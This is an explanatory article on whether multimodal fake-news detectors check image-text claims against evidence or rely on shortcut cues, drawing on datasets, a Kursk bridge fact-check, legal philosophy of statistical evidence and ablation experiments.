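# Do multimodal fake-news detectors check claims against evidence, or recognise what usually accompanies falsehood?

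## What the detectors are given, and what checking a claim would involve

Multimodal fake-news detectors are programs that classify whether a post combining words with a picture is false. "Multimodal" means only that the input comes in more than one form. Some detectors also take video or sound, but the standard research case is an image-text pair, which is a single picture and the caption or post published with it. The detector takes the pair and outputs a label, usually just true or false.

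Pictures matter here because many false claims rely on them. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *AMMeBa*, had human raters annotate claims from 135,838 English-language fact-checks, running to November 2023, and found that about 80% of the recent claims depended on a picture, a video or a recording. A claim counted as dependent if, without the media, it would become incoherent, lose its evidence, lose much of its force or disappear. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking*, estimate that a person needs about a day to debunk a typical claim and write it up, which explains much of the appeal of software that returns a verdict at once.

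### From a post to a label

Most of these detectors follow one plan. A text encoder, which is a neural network with earlier training on large amounts of text, turns the caption into a list of numbers (a vector). An image encoder does the same for the picture. A fusion step combines the two vectors, and a classifier turns the result into a probability that the post is false. In notation adapted from a survey of the field by Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026), *The Paradigm Shift*:

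$$P(\text{false} \mid T, I) = \sigma\big(f(\phi(T), \psi(I))\big)$$

Here $T$ is the text and $I$ the image, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are their encoders, $f$ covers both fusion and classifier, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The simplest fusion joins the two vectors end to end. Other designs use attention, which weights each part of the input according to the other parts. Training adjusts $f$, and sometimes the encoders, on many labelled pairs until the system gives high probabilities to the pairs labelled "false".

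Many detectors borrow both encoders from CLIP, an image-text model from 2021. As Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, explain, CLIP has separate encoders for image and text, and its training on 400 million pairs from the web pushes the vectors of a picture and its own caption to point the same way. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

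The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A detector can use this number directly, for instance by treating $1 - \text{sim}$ as a score for how badly text and image disagree. CLIP is very good at detecting whether a picture and a caption concern the same sort of thing. When Luo and colleagues tested it on news captions, each with the original picture and four random ones, it picked the original 97.39% of the time. But Ai and colleagues report that models of this family have systematic trouble with negation, spatial relations and matching attributes to objects, so a caption that contradicts its picture can still get a high similarity score.

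In the detector built for the experiments in *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023), for example, CLIP converts the image and the caption into 768 numbers each, a small attention network combines them, and a final layer outputs the label. The detector has only those 1,536 numbers and what it learned in training to work from, with no search engine or archive. In newer systems, a vision-language model, a large model that takes images and text and answers in text, performs the whole task and can give reasons along with the label.

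Whatever a detector's design, a great deal depends on what it receives. *Self-Reflective Multi-modal Reasoning for Short-Video Fake News Detection* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into content-oriented detectors, which receive only the post, and evidence-based detectors, which also receive texts or images retrieved by a search as evidence.

Evidence-based detection can involve much more than assigning a label. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which each system receives a real claim with its images, date and place. The system must return evidence and one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting. A correct verdict scores nothing unless the system also recovers about 30% of the evidence that human annotators found. The winning entry scored 0.5455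 out of 1, compared with 0.1136 for the organisers' baseline. A plain true-or-false detector cannot answer "not enough evidence", so it must choose true or false even when its input doesn't show which is correct.

### Ways for a pair to be false

An out-of-context pair combines a real image with a true caption about something else. One of Luo and colleagues' examples pairs a caption about the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami with a photograph of a highway wrecked by an earthquake in Chile.

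A miscaptioned image is also real, but its caption says something false about it, such as the wrong place, date or person. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a music festival's grounds covered in litter. The caption dated the scene to June 2022, after a speech by the climate activist Greta Thunberg, but the photograph was from 2015.

Dufour and colleagues group both of these under "context manipulations", which outnumber altered images throughout their data. They were surprised to find that in most of these cases the false context is text overlaid on the image itself. The research therefore simplifies when it divides each item into one image and one caption, since much real material isn't divided that way.

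A manipulated image is one that somebody has altered or generated, such as a photograph of a flooded subway station with a shark added, or the fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest that circulated in 2023. Editing and image generators can leave traces that forensic software detects, but an untouched photograph with a false caption usually has none.

The last category overlaps with the others. In a one-sided falsehood, either the text or the image carries the falsehood and the other adds little. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who call this asymmetric multimodal misinformation, cite a claim about dead people turning up to vote, published with a picture that merely suits the theme. A reader could refute the claim just as well without seeing the picture. The shark is also one-sided if its caption only repeats what the picture shows, but there the image carries the falsehood. Papadopoulos and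 colleagues acknowledge that the falsehood in miscaptioned images also lies mainly in the text, but they count these as two-sided because the text misrepresents something in that particular picture.

### The bridge that was not in Kursk

On 1 May 2022 the governor of Russia's Kursk region, which borders Ukraine, announced that a railway bridge had partly collapsed. According to the regional statement quoted in *2020 Photo Shared as Recent Bridge Collapse in Russia* (Harize, 2022), someone had planted an explosive device on the bridge. Within days people were sharing a photograph of a broken railway bridge, half under water. One Facebook caption began, "Oh no! A railway bridge in #Kursk region has collapsed".

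Atienza (2022), in *FACT CHECK*, ran the photograph through a reverse image search, which finds web pages carrying the same or a similar picture. The search led to a 2020 Russian news article about a bridge in Murmansk, more than 2,000 kilometres from Kursk. Kulkarni (2022), in *False*, also found the picture on the website of Russia's emergencies ministry, which blamed heavy snowmelt and high water in the Kola river. Kulkarni then located the bridge using a newspaper report of 1 June 2020, which placed it at kilometre 1,436 of the Oktyabrskaya railway, and confirmed the location with a video of 4 June.

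The photograph was genuine, so a search for signs of editing would have found nothing. The caption's opening sentence was also true, because a railway bridge in the Kursk region had collapsed, and anyone who checked only the text against the news would have confirmed it. The photograph and caption also matched, since both were of a collapsed railway bridge, so a similarity score that registers this shared content should not be low. The only falsehood was the implied claim that the photograph showed the Kursk bridge. An older publication of the same photograph exposed this.

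Even the professional verdicts differ a little. Atienza rated the post "misleading" and Kulkarni "false". A benchmark with two labels has to flatten that.

Papadopoulos and colleagues make three pairs from this case for VERITE, their set of test pairs. The photograph with a caption that places it in 2022, during the Russia-Ukraine war, is labelled miscaptioned. The same photograph with a caption that says June 2020, Murmansk, is labelled true. That true caption with a photograph of a different collapsed railway bridge, in Chile, is labelled out of context. The photograph and the true caption each appear in both a true and a false pair, so that neither alone reveals the label. The original Facebook caption could have been classed as either miscaptioned or out of context, since it was true of another bridge and false of this one. The researchers avoid this ambiguity by rewording captions to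 open with a phrase such as "An image shows", which makes the implied claim explicit.

### What a fact-checker has to find out

Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024), in *"Image, Tell me your story!" Predicting the original meta-context of visual misinformation*, work from five questions that journalists use to verify images. To these, Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, in effect adds two more, since the verdict on a pair also depends on whether the image is authentic and whether the statement itself holds. A fact-checker therefore needs to know:

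- whether the picture appeared anywhere before (the bridge did, in June 2020);
- who took or made it;
- when (before the collapse in Kursk, by almost two years);
- where (over the Kola river, in the Murmansk region);
- why (usually to report an event, here a flood);
- whether anyone has altered it;
- whether the accompanying statement is true, and true of this picture.

Some of these answers are visible in the image. One false claim in Dufour and colleagues' collection presents a picture of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya. Anyone who recognises the building can reject the claim. Road signs, clothing and the angle of the sun can also narrow down a place or a time.

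Often, though, the pixels don't contain the answer. A camera may write the date into the image file, but most social media platforms remove it on upload. A washed-out bridge looks the same in June 2020 as in May 2022. When Tonglet and colleagues gave two models only the image and asked for its date, GPT-4 was exactly right for 0.17% of the images and Llava 1.5 for none. Adding text from web pages that carried the picture raised the best result to 7.58%. Those models are old by now and an exact date is a harsh standard, so the figures are weak evidence of what current systems can do, particularly with places. But even a model that is better at analysing images cannot recover a date that the picture does not contain. A model might recognise the bridge because the photograph and its original caption were in its training data, but it would then be relying on a remembered source outside the pair.

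Human fact-checkers also do most of their work outside the post. Of the fact-checking articles behind Tonglet and colleagues' dataset, 86% mention reverse image search and about 2% mention geolocation techniques, though these figures come from keyword counts and probably miss some less conspicuous methods. For the AVerImaTeC claims, annotators recorded written evidence in 85 to 90% of cases, reverse image search in 50 to 67%, and analysis of the image itself in only 21 to 24%, depending on the portion of the data. However, the single search engine that Tonglet and colleagues used found a readable page with the picture for only 66.2% of the images known to have appeared before.

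### Where the pairs and their labels come from

A content-oriented detector learns what "false" means from its training pairs, so the origin of those pairs matters. Seven datasets recur in the literature.

- VMU-Twitter grew out of a 2016 contest in verifying images. It holds about 17,500 tweets but only 514 images, and by Papadopoulos and colleagues' account most of the images are edited or digitally made.
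- Weibo, which takes its name from the Chinese platform, has 9,528 image-text items in Chinese. Akhtar and colleagues give its sources as Weibo and news, and it uses two labels.
- GossipCop consists of entertainment stories that, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MMFakeBench*, derive from fact-checking websites.
- Fakeddit contains over a million Reddit posts, roughly 64% of them with an image. Nakamura, Levy and Wang (2019), in *r/Fakeddit*, labelled each post by the theme of the forum it came from, without judging posts one by one. Everything from the satire forum "theonion" counts as satire, and the "manipulated" class comes entirely from comments in a forum for playful photo editing.
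- COSMOS draws its test images from news outlets and the fact-checking site Snopes. Aneja, Bregler and Nießner (2021), in *COSMOS*, paired each of 1,700 images with two captions and judged by hand whether the captions put the image to conflicting uses.
- NewsCLIPpings takes real captions and photographs from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. Software keeps the original pairing as the true example and picks a plausible photograph from another story for the false one, so the label follows from the construction. A 2022 extension, which *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) describes and uses, adds retrieved evidence to a balanced portion of these pairs.
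- MMFakeBench has 11,000 pairs, which Liu and colleagues assembled from earlier datasets (several of the above among them) and from text and image generators. False text accounts for 30%, false images for 10%, mismatches between the two for 30%, and true pairs for the rest.

These collections differ widely in how often items labelled "false" make a false claim. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined 300 random Fakeddit pairs and judged that only about 14% were misinformation in which text and image work together. About 45% were one-sided, and most of the rest were memes, visual jokes and similar material. They call this a rough estimate, and it rests on their own reading of the pairs. Even so, a detector can score highly on Fakeddit largely by telling joke forums from news forums, which does not involve checking claims.

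A detector checks a claim, in a usefully strict sense, if it bases its verdict on how the claim relates to evidence about it, so that the verdict changes when that relation changes. It is impossible to tell from the label alone whether a detector has done this. It might mark the Kursk post "false" because the post resembles those labelled "false" in training, or because it has evidence that the bridge in the photograph did not fall in Kursk in 2022.

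## Why learning to predict labels does not require checking claims

A detector learns only from the difference between its output and the label, usually measured by cross-entropy. If the detector assigns probability $p$ to a post being false, its loss is $-\log p$ when the label is "false" and $-\log(1-p)$ when the label is "true". Training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over all the labelled posts.

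Take the training posts that share some set of features, and let $q$ be the fraction of them with the label "false". The average loss on this group is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and it is smallest when $p = q$. The best output a detector can learn is therefore the frequency of "false" among posts that are alike in the features it uses. If those features include a 2020 news article about Murmansk with the same photograph as the Kursk post, the frequency may be close to 1, and for a good reason. If they include only an exclamation and a picture of wreckage, the frequency is whatever it happened to be in the training data. Cross-entropy has no term for why a feature goes with a label. Any feature that improves the prediction lowers the loss, whatever its relation to the claim.

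### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its common name. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the pictures by the location of the shapes, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

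At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). People would expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the data showed that this was the right rule. The usual test couldn't reveal that the network had used another rule, because researchers normally split one collection at random into training and test sets. Both sets then have the same correlations, so all three rules pass.

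The same thing happens outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia from X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases. News classifiers can similarly learn to recognise the publisher. *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, a 2020 study of 103,219 documents from 223 online sources, found that general-purpose text classifiers with seemingly good scores had overfitted to the sources in their training data.

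It's less obvious why a network should prefer the shortcut when a better feature is also available. Part of the answer, according to Geirhos and colleagues, is that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, because little loss remains to be removed. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, add a mathematical account of the order in which features are learned. They show that the part of the error associated with feature $i$ shrinks over training time $t$ as

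$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is larger for features that dominate a large share of the training examples. Suppose one feature has a $\lambda$ ten times that of another. By the time training has removed 99% of the error associated with the first, about 63% of the error associated with the second is still there. The dominant feature also keeps more influence on the output after training has finished, provided that the examples within each group vary, as real ones do.

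The proofs cover only linear networks, which are far simpler than any detector in use. But Lim and colleagues found a matching pattern in experiments with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Shortcuts were more readily available to the network than the intended features, even though the shortcuts predicted the labels less well.

Fake-news detectors are probably vulnerable to learning shortcuts. A text encoder can register alarmist wording directly. Comparing a caption with its picture is harder, and a model that only adds a text score to an image score provably can't do it. Comparing either with an archive requires a search, which a content-oriented detector doesn't do. This doesn't show that a particular detector relies on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues accept that networks can acquire sophisticated abilities, but advise against crediting a network with one when a shortcut would explain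 its score equally well.

Researchers mean different things by a bad correlation. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found that 44% objected to correlations that fail on new data and 36% to correlations that are irrelevant to the task. Only 4% used the statistician's definition, a correlation without causation. Either of the first two objections can apply without the other. Bell and Wang point out that bright nights go with large tides because both depend on the phase of the moon, so brightness could predict the tide without affecting it. They also note that no correlation holds under every conceivable change of data, so "fails on new data" is an incomplete definition unless it specifies which data.

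For fake news, it is more useful to define a shortcut as a cue that predicts the label in a dataset but has no bearing on whether the particular claim is true. Such a cue might keep working for years, but a detector that relied on it still wouldn't be checking claims.

### Two classifiers with the same score

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 posts, half are false. Alarmist wording ("SHOCKING", "share before they delete this") appears in 90% of the false posts and 10% of the true ones.

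A classifier that classifies posts by their wording labels every alarmist post false and every calm post true. It correctly labels 450 false posts and 450 true ones out of 1,000 posts, an accuracy of 90%.

A checker that does not use the wording finds decisive evidence for 800 of the 1,000 posts (400 true and 400 false) and judges all of those correctly. It guesses at random on the other 200 and gets about 100 right, so it also scores about 90%.

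Each classifier marks about 500 posts as false, about 450 of them correctly. Both therefore have 90% precision (the share of "false" verdicts that are correct) and 90% recall (the share of false posts caught), so reporting more of the usual metrics alongside accuracy wouldn't distinguish the two.

The table varies only how often the alarmist wording occurs. Its last column adds a hybrid, which uses evidence when it finds any and otherwise relies on wording. The hybrid's scores assume that alarmist wording is equally common in posts with and without decisive evidence.

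| Alarmist wording occurs in | Wording classifier | Checker | Hybrid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% of false posts, 10% of true posts | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% of false posts, 50% of true posts | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% of false posts, 90% of true posts | 10% | 90% | 82% |

Only the first row corresponds to an ordinary test. The hybrid does best there, so training on such data would favour using the cue even in a detector that can check claims. Real detectors may well lie somewhere between the two pure types.

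The incentive to learn checking also looks weak when measured by the accuracy it would add. On this data, a classifier that relies on wording can gain eight percentage points by learning to check claims. If wording alone gave the right label 99% of the time, the gain would shrink to 0.8 points. Checking is also much harder to learn than wording. Collecting more posts of the same kind would change neither figure.

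A tester could tell the two classifiers apart without altering any data by scoring them on the 50 false posts with calm wording. The wording classifier gets none of these right, and the checker gets about 45. But the tester would first have to suspect that wording matters. *MM-SpuBench (2024)*, a benchmark for models that take images and text, has the same limitation, because building test data in which a misleading correlation no longer holds requires knowing the misleading attribute beforehand. A network that takes 1,536 numbers as input can combine many cues that nobody has a name for.

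In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) reversed such cues for text detectors, as in the reversed row, and accuracy fell steeply on many datasets.

### The case for counting cues as evidence

A serious objection is that saying alarmist wording has "no bearing" on the claim seems to ignore information. On the Bayesian view of evidence, a feature supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Alarmist wording is nine times as common in the invented false posts as in the true ones, so it is evidence of falsehood.

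The correlation may also hold outside the dataset. An essay on the language of fake news from the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, notes that facts and falsehoods use the same dictionaries and grammars, but that stylistic differences can point to a writer's intentions. *Capturing the Style of Fake News* presents two classifiers designed to respond to style itself, which remained highly accurate in more realistic tests. People use such correlations too. Someone who has caught a website inventing stories will reasonably doubt its next one before checking it.

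How much should a cue move a reader? In the invented test set half the posts were false. Assume instead that 5% are, which is again an invented figure but a less artificial one for a stream of ordinary posts. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{alarmist}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.045}{0.140} \approx 0.32$$

The wording raises the probability of falsehood from 5% to 32%, and calm wording lowers it to about 0.6%. These large shifts give a reader useful information.

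Still, a post with a 32% chance of being false is probably true. Out of 10,000 posts, the wording classifier would mark 1,400 as false, and 950 of those would be true. Its accuracy would still be 90%, but a program that called every post true would get 95%. A Bayesian would therefore also object to the wording classifier, because it still labels alarmist posts false when their chance of being false has dropped from 90% in the balanced test set to 32% in this population.

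(The coin-tossing checker would do no better here. It too would mark about 1,400 posts as false and be wrong about 950. But all of its mistakes come from the coin. If it could answer "not enough evidence", it would mark 400 posts as false, all correctly, and leave 2,000 undecided. Two-label benchmarks make a checker hide the thing that distinguishes it.)

Combining cues can raise a low probability to a high one. Suppose that alarmist wording, an obscure source and a synthetic-looking image each occur in 90% of false posts and 10% of true ones, independently within each group. If a post has all three, its odds of being false are $9^3 = 729$ times the prior odds of 1 to 19, which makes it 97.5% likely to be false. Real cues tend to occur together, so the third would add less than the first. But a detector could still assign a probability of 97.5% from cues alone, and that probability could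 be accurate. If probability is all that matters, the detector's verdict is as well founded as that of a fact-checker who is 97.5% sure after searching an archive.

### Evidence about the particular case

Legal philosophers have argued for decades over whether probability is all that matters. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) opens with a standard example in which a bus causes harm. A court may rely on a witness who is right about 70% of the time and identifies the bus as a Blue Bus Company bus. But if there is no witness and the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, courts will typically refuse to find against it, even though the probability is the same.

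Thomson (1986) describes a similar case in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*. A taxi forces Mrs. Smith off the road at night. She can't see its colour, but six of every ten cabs in town belong to Red Cab. It is therefore 60% probable that a Red Cab taxi was responsible, which meets the civil standard of "more probable than not". Yet most people feel uneasy about making the company pay.

Thomson suggests that what people find missing is an appropriate causal connection between the evidence and the fact at issue. If a witness says that the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. The evidence can also help to cause the fact. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would help to explain the accident. Or both may have a common cause. If a red cab with a drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on, the driver's drunkenness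 could explain both accidents. Evidence of these kinds is individualised. Red Cab's share of the market has no such connection with this accident, so if a jury relied on it and reached the right answer, Thomson would call that "just luck".

The Kursk photograph fits this account well. A 2020 article about a bridge in Murmansk carried the picture because it showed that bridge, so the fact at issue, where the photograph was taken, explains the evidence. Whoever wrote "Oh no!" was reacting to news of a real collapse, and that reaction has no comparable connection with the photograph's location.

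Some cues, however, can count as individualised evidence under Thomson's distinction. She says explicitly that numbers can be evidence of this kind. If the racial make-up of a firm's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection of a particular applicant. Similarly, someone who invents a story to attract clicks may write it in an alarmist way for the same reason. The motive is then a common cause of the falsehood and the style, like the driver's drunkenness. A source's record of fabrication can also be evidence of this kind, so the Bayesian's example of the untrustworthy website is a good one. The bare contrast between "patterns" and "evidence" is therefore too crude.

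Training on labels can't distinguish a cue that is connected to falsehood from one that accompanies it by accident. Alarmist wording might predict "false" because liars write that way, or because the false posts in the dataset came from tabloids and the true ones from a news agency. The correlation, and therefore the training loss, could be the same in both cases. *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics* (2024) compared news about the economy, entertainment, health, science and sports, and found that the linguistic features separating credible from deceptive articles differed by topic. That would be odd if a single mechanism connected a given style with falsehood everywhere.

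One standard reply is that all evidence is statistical. We trust an eyewitness because such witnesses are usually right, and a dated web page because such dates are usually correct. Thomson thinks this may be true but is no problem, because statistics can make people more or less confident that a causal connection exists, while evidence still requires the connection itself. Separating bare statistics from individualised evidence takes some care when software is involved. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl object to systems whose predictions rest on bare statistics, but argue that a computed DNA match may in some cases count as individualised evidence.

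### Would the verdict have been different?

Enoch and colleagues approach the problem through sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who believes their lottery ticket has lost only because the odds were a million to one would still believe it if the ticket had won. Someone who read the results in a newspaper would probably have believed otherwise if the ticket had won, even though newspapers sometimes print errors. The two bus cases differ in the same way. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses.

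When a detector has called a post false, we can also ask whether its verdict would have been different had the claim been true. Suppose the photograph in the Kursk post had shown the Kursk bridge. The reverse image search would have found no copy from 2020. A verdict based on that copy would therefore have changed, while one based on "Oh no!" would have stayed the same.

The invented figures don't show that the verdict would have been different had this post been true. The Bayesian can again cite them to argue that it would, since only 10% of true posts are alarmist and a true version of this post would therefore most probably have been calm. But the 10% describes the wording of other posts, most of them by other people. Whether this post would have been calm depends on why its author wrote as they did, and somebody who is upset about a collapsed bridge will probably write the same words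 above a genuine photograph as above a mistaken one. Where the alarm stems from an intention to deceive, the answer may be different, as it was under Thomson's account.

A tester can measure a detector's sensitivity to evidence by keeping the post fixed, changing the evidence from refuting the claim to supporting it, and recording whether the verdict changes. This sensitivity is very nearly the definition of checking a claim.

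The two kinds of evidence also differ in whether their errors need explaining. If the wording classifier wrongly marks an alarmist post as false, nobody needs to look for a reason, because one true post in ten is alarmist. If a photograph appears in an article dated 2020 but shows an event of 2022, the mismatch needs an explanation, perhaps an incorrect date or a later edit to the page. Enoch and colleagues take this difference from the philosopher Martin Smith and mention it as closely related to sensitivity.

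But the same three philosophers think sensitivity should count for less than one might expect. They ask readers which of two criminal justice systems they would choose for their own children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that accepts other evidence too but convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues choose the second, and call preferring the first a kind of fetishism. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, goes further and defends statistical evidence as sufficient for conviction or liability. Scholars also disagree about whether sensitivity is the right condition at all. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their account against Michael Pardo, who holds that the legally relevant property is safety (roughly, that the belief could not easily have been wrong).

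It seems right to put accuracy first for fake news as well. If a detector based on cues made fewer mistakes than one that checked claims, and would continue to do so, it would be perverse to prefer the checker because it reaches its verdicts in a better way. But a test score doesn't show whether the advantage will last, because it measures accuracy only while the correlation between cues and falsehood holds. When writers' habits change, the wording classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% or 10%, while the checker's stays at 90% as long as the archives remain available and accurate. In practice, sensitivity is valuable largely because it gives a reason to expect that accuracy will last.

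Enoch and colleagues argue that sensitivity matters in law because of incentives, and their argument applies fairly well to social media. They imagine John outside a stadium where 98% of the crowd got in without paying. If courts convict on that percentage alone, John will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. Similarly, if a platform penalises alarmist wording, a liar can escape the penalty by writing calmly. Wan and colleagues note that a language model given a simple instruction will rewrite a false story to make it more convincing. An honest but excitable writer is penalised anyway, so the penalty gives neither writer a reason to get the facts right.

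### Using cues to decide what to check

These arguments don't count against using cues to decide which posts to check. Enoch and colleagues note that some decisions about allocating resources or taking precautions can rest on statistics without seeming even initially suspect. Fact-checkers' time is scarce, since Akhtar and colleagues estimate that a typical claim takes about a day to check. In the invented stream of 10,000 posts, 500 are false. A team that could check 1,400 posts would find about 70 of the false ones by picking at random and 450 by picking the alarmist posts.

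In this role the detector flags items to check first, and a person or another system then looks for evidence. *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation* (2025) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that such models are at most a kind of recommender system and not literal truth detectors.

Whether a cue justifies acting on a post depends on the action. Thomson argues that the more people stand to lose by relying on a mistaken assertion, the surer the speaker must be of having more than good odds that it is true. A cue may be enough to justify a prompt to read the article before sharing it, but not a public label saying that the claim is false, because the label invites readers to rely on a finding that nobody has made. If 5% of posts were false, the wording classifier would put that label on two true posts for every false one.

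Even a team that uses a cue only to sort posts needs to keep measuring its strength on the posts it actually receives, since that strength can differ by topic and can change once writers learn about the cue. The 50 calm falsehoods are a harder problem. They are mixed in with 8,550 true calm posts, and a team that checks only what the detector flags will never find them. If developers then treat the unflagged posts as true when they retrain the detector, every falsehood in the new data will be alarmist, and the cue will appear to catch all of them. Checking a random sample of the calm posts as well would expose the error, but the team would spend many days on posts that turn out to be true.

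## Experiments that remove or swap the text or the image

Testing a detector on calmly worded falsehoods only helps a tester who already suspects that wording matters. A cruder experiment, which requires no such suspicion, is to remove the whole text or the whole image and measure how far the score falls. If a detector does just as well without the image, its score can't depend on comparing the image with anything.

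Researchers remove or swap the text or the image in two ways. Some train a detector on only the text or only the image. The score of this single-input baseline shows how well that input predicts the label in a given dataset. Others alter the test posts given to an already trained detector, for instance by blanking the image or replacing it with one from another post. Any drop in performance shows what that detector relies on, but some of the drop may occur only because the altered posts are unlike anything in its training data.

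### Single inputs that beat the pair

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained single-input baselines on VMU-Twitter, a collection of tweets that grew out of an image-verification contest. They varied the input but used the same CLIP features and nearly the same small network.

| Input to the detector | Accuracy on VMU-Twitter |
|---|---:|
| Image only | 83.7% |
| Caption only | 74.7% |
| Both, joined end to end | 80.5% |
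| Both, combined by attention | 79.7% |

Answering "false" every time would have scored about 57%. The image-only detector also did slightly better than five published multimodal detectors, which scored between 71.5% and 83.1%. Those detectors used other encoders, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

Papadopoulos and colleagues first used the same procedure as earlier researchers to keep the results comparable, but those researchers had apparently chosen their settings by looking at the test set. Papadopoulos and colleagues then corrected this flaw by using a separate validation set. The image-only detector scored 81.0% and the two multimodal detectors 77.3% and 76.7%, so the order stayed the same.

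They also gave a trained multimodal detector the same picture with three captions, its own and two from other posts. The detector's verdict was "true" each time, even though the relation between caption and picture had changed. This failure bears directly on whether detectors check claims against evidence, but a single example doesn't show how common it is.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give two explanations. First, many of the images in VMU-Twitter are edited, so those falsehoods are in the image alone. Second, the images repeat. The 16,440 training tweets share 410 images, about 40 tweets per image, and the 1,090 test tweets share 104. A network trained on the same image with about 40 different texts can reduce its loss quickly by learning the image and ignoring the text.

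The repetition also makes the result less certain. With about ten tweets per test image, the 3.2-point lead over the better multimodal detector amounts to some 35 tweets, or three or four images, which is too few to show that captions do harm. Still, a multimodal benchmark has a problem if adding the captions brings no visible benefit.

On COSMOS, a set of news and Snopes images, the best detector used only text and scored 72.6%, while multimodal detectors with the same training data scored 66.9% and 61.8%. In a sample of 200 COSMOS pairs, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that 48% were one-sided, with the falsehood mostly in the text.

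The origin of the captions probably contributed as well. The winning detector was trained on news photographs with their own captions as true pairs, and news photographs with misleading captions from Reddit as false ones. In COSMOS, the true pairs come from news outlets and the false ones from Snopes. A text classifier could therefore classify some pairs correctly in both datasets by separating news prose from other writing. Training on out-of-context pairs, in which every caption is a genuine news caption, removed this cue. The text-only detectors trained this way scored between 47% and 50% on COSMOS, no better than guessing, and the multimodal ones scored only 51% to 53%.

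None of this is inevitable. The same network gives quite different results when both training and test pairs come from a single collection:

| Dataset | Caption only | Image only | Both, with attention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Out-of-context pairs, random image on the same topic | 50.0% | 50.0% | 96.6% |
| NewsCLIPpings, image chosen by similar caption | 50.0% | 53.7% | 84.3% |
| Fakeddit | 90.9% | 90.1% | 94.5% |

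In out-of-context pairs, the caption and the photograph are both genuine, so a detector needs both to score well. It may use them only for a rough comparison of subject matter, which would explain why accuracy drops when the wrong image is more plausible. On Fakeddit, the title or the picture alone is nearly sufficient, evidently because either one is usually enough to identify the forum that determined the label.

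### Detectors that keep their verdict when the picture changes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story*, compared five multimodal detectors on GossipCop, Weibo and a version of VMU-Twitter with 514 images. Two of the detectors join a standard text encoder to a standard image encoder, and a third is built on CLIP. The other two are CAFE, which weights its features by how far text and image disagree, and BMR, which combines several expert networks. The researchers either blanked one input, using a white picture for the image or padding for the text, or replaced it with the one from another post.

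The ranges below cover the five detectors and give the accuracy lost, in percentage points, according to Wang and colleagues.

| Alteration | GossipCop | Weibo | Twitter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White picture | 0.0–2.2 | 0.2–3.9 | 0.3–2.5 |
| Picture from another post | 0.1–2.3 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.8–4.1 |
| No text | 3.3–25.7 | 15.6–39.3 | 6.0–19.2 |
| Text from another post | 13.5–16.0 | 20.1–37.3 | 5.3–20.2 |

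Replacing the picture cost less than three points in 13 of the 15 cases.

The detectors were very probably trained on intact posts and only tested on the altered ones. The paper mentions training only for the intact version, and the scores fit that reading. The simplest detector, which joins the encoders ResNet and BERT, scored about 87% on GossipCop and lost 25.7 points without text, which leaves roughly 61%. A detector retrained on pictures alone would have learned to score at least 80%, because 80% of GossipCop's posts are real and it could reach that score by always answering "real". Wang and colleagues also remark that BMR, on Twitter posts without text, tends to classify everything as real with high confidence, which looks like a trained detector receiving a kind of input it has never had before. The experiment therefore measures what trained detectors rely on, not how much a detector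 could learn from the pictures alone.

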